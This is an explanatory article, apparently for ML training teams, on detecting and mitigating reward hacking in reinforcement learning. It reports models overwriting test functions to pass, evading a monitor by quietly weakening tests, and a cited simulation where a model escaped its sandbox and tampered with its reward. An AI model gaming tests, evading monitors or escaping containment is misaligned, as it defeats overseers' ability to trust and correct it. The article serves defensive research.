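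The best comparison of these options comes from a coding environment with a simple loophole. Qwen3-4B solves programming problems, and a function called run_tests() checks its work. If the model writes its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one. In a first round of experiments, with three runs per method, the model began to hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every run without an intervention. After training, it hacked on about 79% of test problems, compared with almost none before.

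When the detector was always right, penalizing flagged outputs kept hacking near 0%, and dropping them from training kept it at 0.9%. Some hacking remained with dropping because some correct programs also overwrote the tests. These weren't counted as hacks, so they stayed in training and reinforced the behavior. Across all runs, including those with imperfect detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four that dropped outputs and one that used penalties. But at the same detector accuracy, dropping reduced coding performance by 2.3 points less than penalties did. Dropping can also fail when the detector discards more than half of a batch, because the few hacks it misses then make up much of what remains.

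The same experiments tested inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model to exploit the loophole during training, then remove that instruction afterwards. They hope the model will link hacking to the instruction and behave normally without it. Some of these runs ended with little hacking and others with almost constant hacking. The prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced coding performance the most.

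Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) returned to this environment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten runs per method and twice as many steps. Most runs with penalties based on a language-model judge or an activation probe still ended in hacking, although a probe penalty had prevented hacking in all three earlier runs that used one. The earlier probe was trained on hacks from this environment, and the new one on other data. When the researchers trained a probe on hacks from their own runs, it suppressed hacking again. This is encouraging for a review team, because a team that has confirmed a shortcut already has such examples.

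The size of the penalty also matters. In this environment a correct program earns 3.5, including 0.5 for code that runs, and a failed one usually earns 0.5. Suppose a detector makes random errors 10% of the time and each flag subtracts 3 from the reward. A hack then earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, and an honest attempt with probability p of success earns 0.5 + 3p − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 + 3p. Hacking therefore still earns more on any problem the policy solves less than 20% of the time. A penalty above 3.75 would make honest attempts earn more on average on every problem, but it would also be subtracted from one honest attempt in ten.

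Wong and colleagues found that penalties worth half the reward for a correct answer did not reduce hacking. When the penalty was twice that reward and scaled with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up producing almost only wrong answers. No method they tried removed hacking completely without some loss of performance. They studied only one fairly small model, and they knew the loopholes in advance.

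### Keeping the review out of the reward

Penalising whatever a monitor flags can teach the model to avoid detection rather than stop hacking. If reviewers' labels or an auditor's verdicts go into the reward, a fall in flags no longer shows that hacking has fallen, so the team needs at least one check that never affects the reward. Using reviews to decide when to stop training and what to repair also favours outputs that pass review somewhat, but the effect is much weaker because the team makes only a handful of these decisions per run, whereas a penalty applies to every batch.

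*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) proposes a way to use a monitor without changing the reward. The method, GRAFT, adds two sets of parameters to the model. An output that the monitor doesn't flag updates both sets. A flagged output keeps its full reward but updates only the "forget" set, at double strength. During the run, developers also train the model on separate tasks with the forget set turned off, so that it can work without it. After training, they delete the forget set, which ideally removes the hacking.

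They tested GRAFT with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles where the model writes both a solution and the test that checks it. The monitor recognised only one hack, replacing the test with one that always passes. When penalised for that hack, the model gave it up but removed a rule from the test in about 26% of outputs, so a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, 1.6% of outputs were hacks after the deletion, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. The model's solve rate on a version of the puzzles that couldn't be hacked was also roughly 16 percentage points higher. When both sets learned from every output, deleting one still left a hack rate of about 22%.

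The evidence is still limited in scale. Apart from this test, the reinforcement learning experiments used a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments, and the monitors were simple rules with planted blind spots. A test with a 32-billion-parameter model used imitation of recorded sessions rather than reinforcement learning, with one run per method. Models trained with GRAFT often learned the intended task less well than models trained with a penalty. GRAFT also fails if the policy produces only hacks, because there is then no honest work to learn from. When only half of the puzzles could be hacked, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

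GRAFT also has to be in place before the policy learns the hack. A team that gets a warning during a run could add GRAFT when restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but Ward and colleagues didn't test this.

### Repairing the reward or the task

If the fault is in a reward model, the team can train it further on pairs of texts that differ only in the shortcut, as *RewardExplainer* does. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead edits the reward head, the last part of the network, which turns its internal activity into a score. If the fault is in a judge's instructions or a set of tests, changing them may take minutes. After any change to the reward, the team rescores saved outputs to check that honest work still scores well.

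One repair may not be enough. Before training, *MiMo-V2.6* had an agent attack its coding environments and then closed the leaks the agent found. For example, it removed later versions of the code from each project's history because these contained the answers. Further attacks repeatedly found more weaknesses, and the repairs continued until the agent couldn't exploit any of the environments.

Changing the mix of tasks can also help. Deng and colleagues used SimHack's forecasts to find the training prompts that contributed most to hacking, and intervening on these prompts delayed hacking in later runs. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, the model hacked in all ten unmonitored runs on hard problems, which it initially solved 20% of the time. On easier problems, which it initially solved 49% of the time, it hacked in only six of ten runs, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average.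 Extending the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so using easier problems seems to have prevented some hacking, not just delayed it. But a developer may need the hard problems to teach the model something new.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint removes the habits the policy has learned since then, including any that reviewers missed, but it also discards real progress. If the team keeps the same reward, the policy will probably learn the shortcut again. If log-odds grow by 0.018 per step, as in the slower hacked runs in CHERRL, a hack rolled back from 20% prevalence to 1% would return to 20% in about 180 steps. The ten hacked runs on hard problems suggest that changing the random seed is unlikely to help much either. When Anthropic rolled back three days of training in February 2026, it also changed the environments.

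The reverse mistake is to repair the reward and continue from the current checkpoint without checking whether the behavior persists. Training with the repaired reward removes a hack that replaces real work, because the hack now scores lower than an honest solution. But a closing phrase that has only lost its bonus may persist, since outputs score the same with or without it. The team can check by training with the repaired reward for 25 steps and counting the phrase again. If it is just as common as before, the team can go back to the last checkpoint where it was rare.

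### The costs of late and false alarms

Watching more closely takes the least effort at first, and it is reasonable while a sign is rare and unconfirmed. However, the next stage of development may start in the meantime. OpenAI eventually removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered them out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so they had to add an instruction telling that model to avoid goblins.

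Anthropic noticed reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 only late in training, and its checks then grew from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. In April 2026, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month to rebuild the system, because the review was falling behind and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and put them back only after fixing them. A month is a long time to freeze changes, but the faults were in the whole system, and repairing one environment at a time had failed to keep up with them.

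A team judging how much a late alarm matters should consider possible harm beyond wasted computing time. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments known to be hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. A run in which the model has only learned to add a flattering closing phrase probably won't end this way.

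For a pause, the comparison can be simple. If pausing costs C and waiting costs L when the shortcut is real, the team should pause when

probability that the shortcut is real > C / L

Reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model cost $2.6 million, or $2,600 per step if we assume a run of 1,000 steps. Pausing for as long as 20 steps would take costs at most $52,000 in idle hardware. If the team instead keeps training until the next full review and then has to discard another 100 steps, it loses $260,000. It should therefore pause if the probability of having to discard those steps is above 20%.

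Suppose one suspicious sign in ten reflects a real shortcut, and a blind count detects 80% of real increases but gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no increase. After one positive count, the probability that the shortcut is real is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64%, which easily justifies a pause. After a second positive count on new samples, it is about 97%, high enough to consider a more expensive response.

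### Fixing the rule in advance

The team should write down its rule for responding to warnings before training starts. Once a run is going well and a release date is close, people have an incentive to find an innocent explanation for a warning. Even without that pressure, reviewers sometimes dismiss real problems, as Anthropic's did. The thresholds below are examples for a reward between 0 and 1.

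| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| A sign looks new in a short review | Define it and count it blind within 25 steps |
| The blind count shows a rise | Pause, count a second batch and run the removal test |
| The second count doesn't confirm the rise | Resume, and count again at the next full review |
| The rise is confirmed, but removal barely changes the reward or makes the answer worse | Resume, and record the evidence |
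| The rise is confirmed, and removal lowers the reward by at least 0.05 without making the answer worse | Repair the reward or task and rescore saved outputs |
| After the repair, under 2% of random outputs contain the shortcut | Resume from the current checkpoint, and count after 10 and 25 steps |
| After the repair, 2% or more contain it | Return to the last checkpoint where it was rare |
| The gold metric falls by more than its margin of error, with no known shortcut | Pause and search the outputs |

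For narrow solutions, running the program on new inputs replaces the removal test. The rule should also name the person who can stop the run and a deputy for nights and weekends. If nobody decides by the deadline, training should stay paused. Anyone who overrides the rule should record the reason before seeing further results.

A team with saved checkpoints from an old run can try the rule on them first. If it would have paused a healthy run five times, the thresholds are too low or the reviewers are watching for too many signs. If it would have let a known hack reach half of all outputs, the team needs lower thresholds or more frequent reviews.
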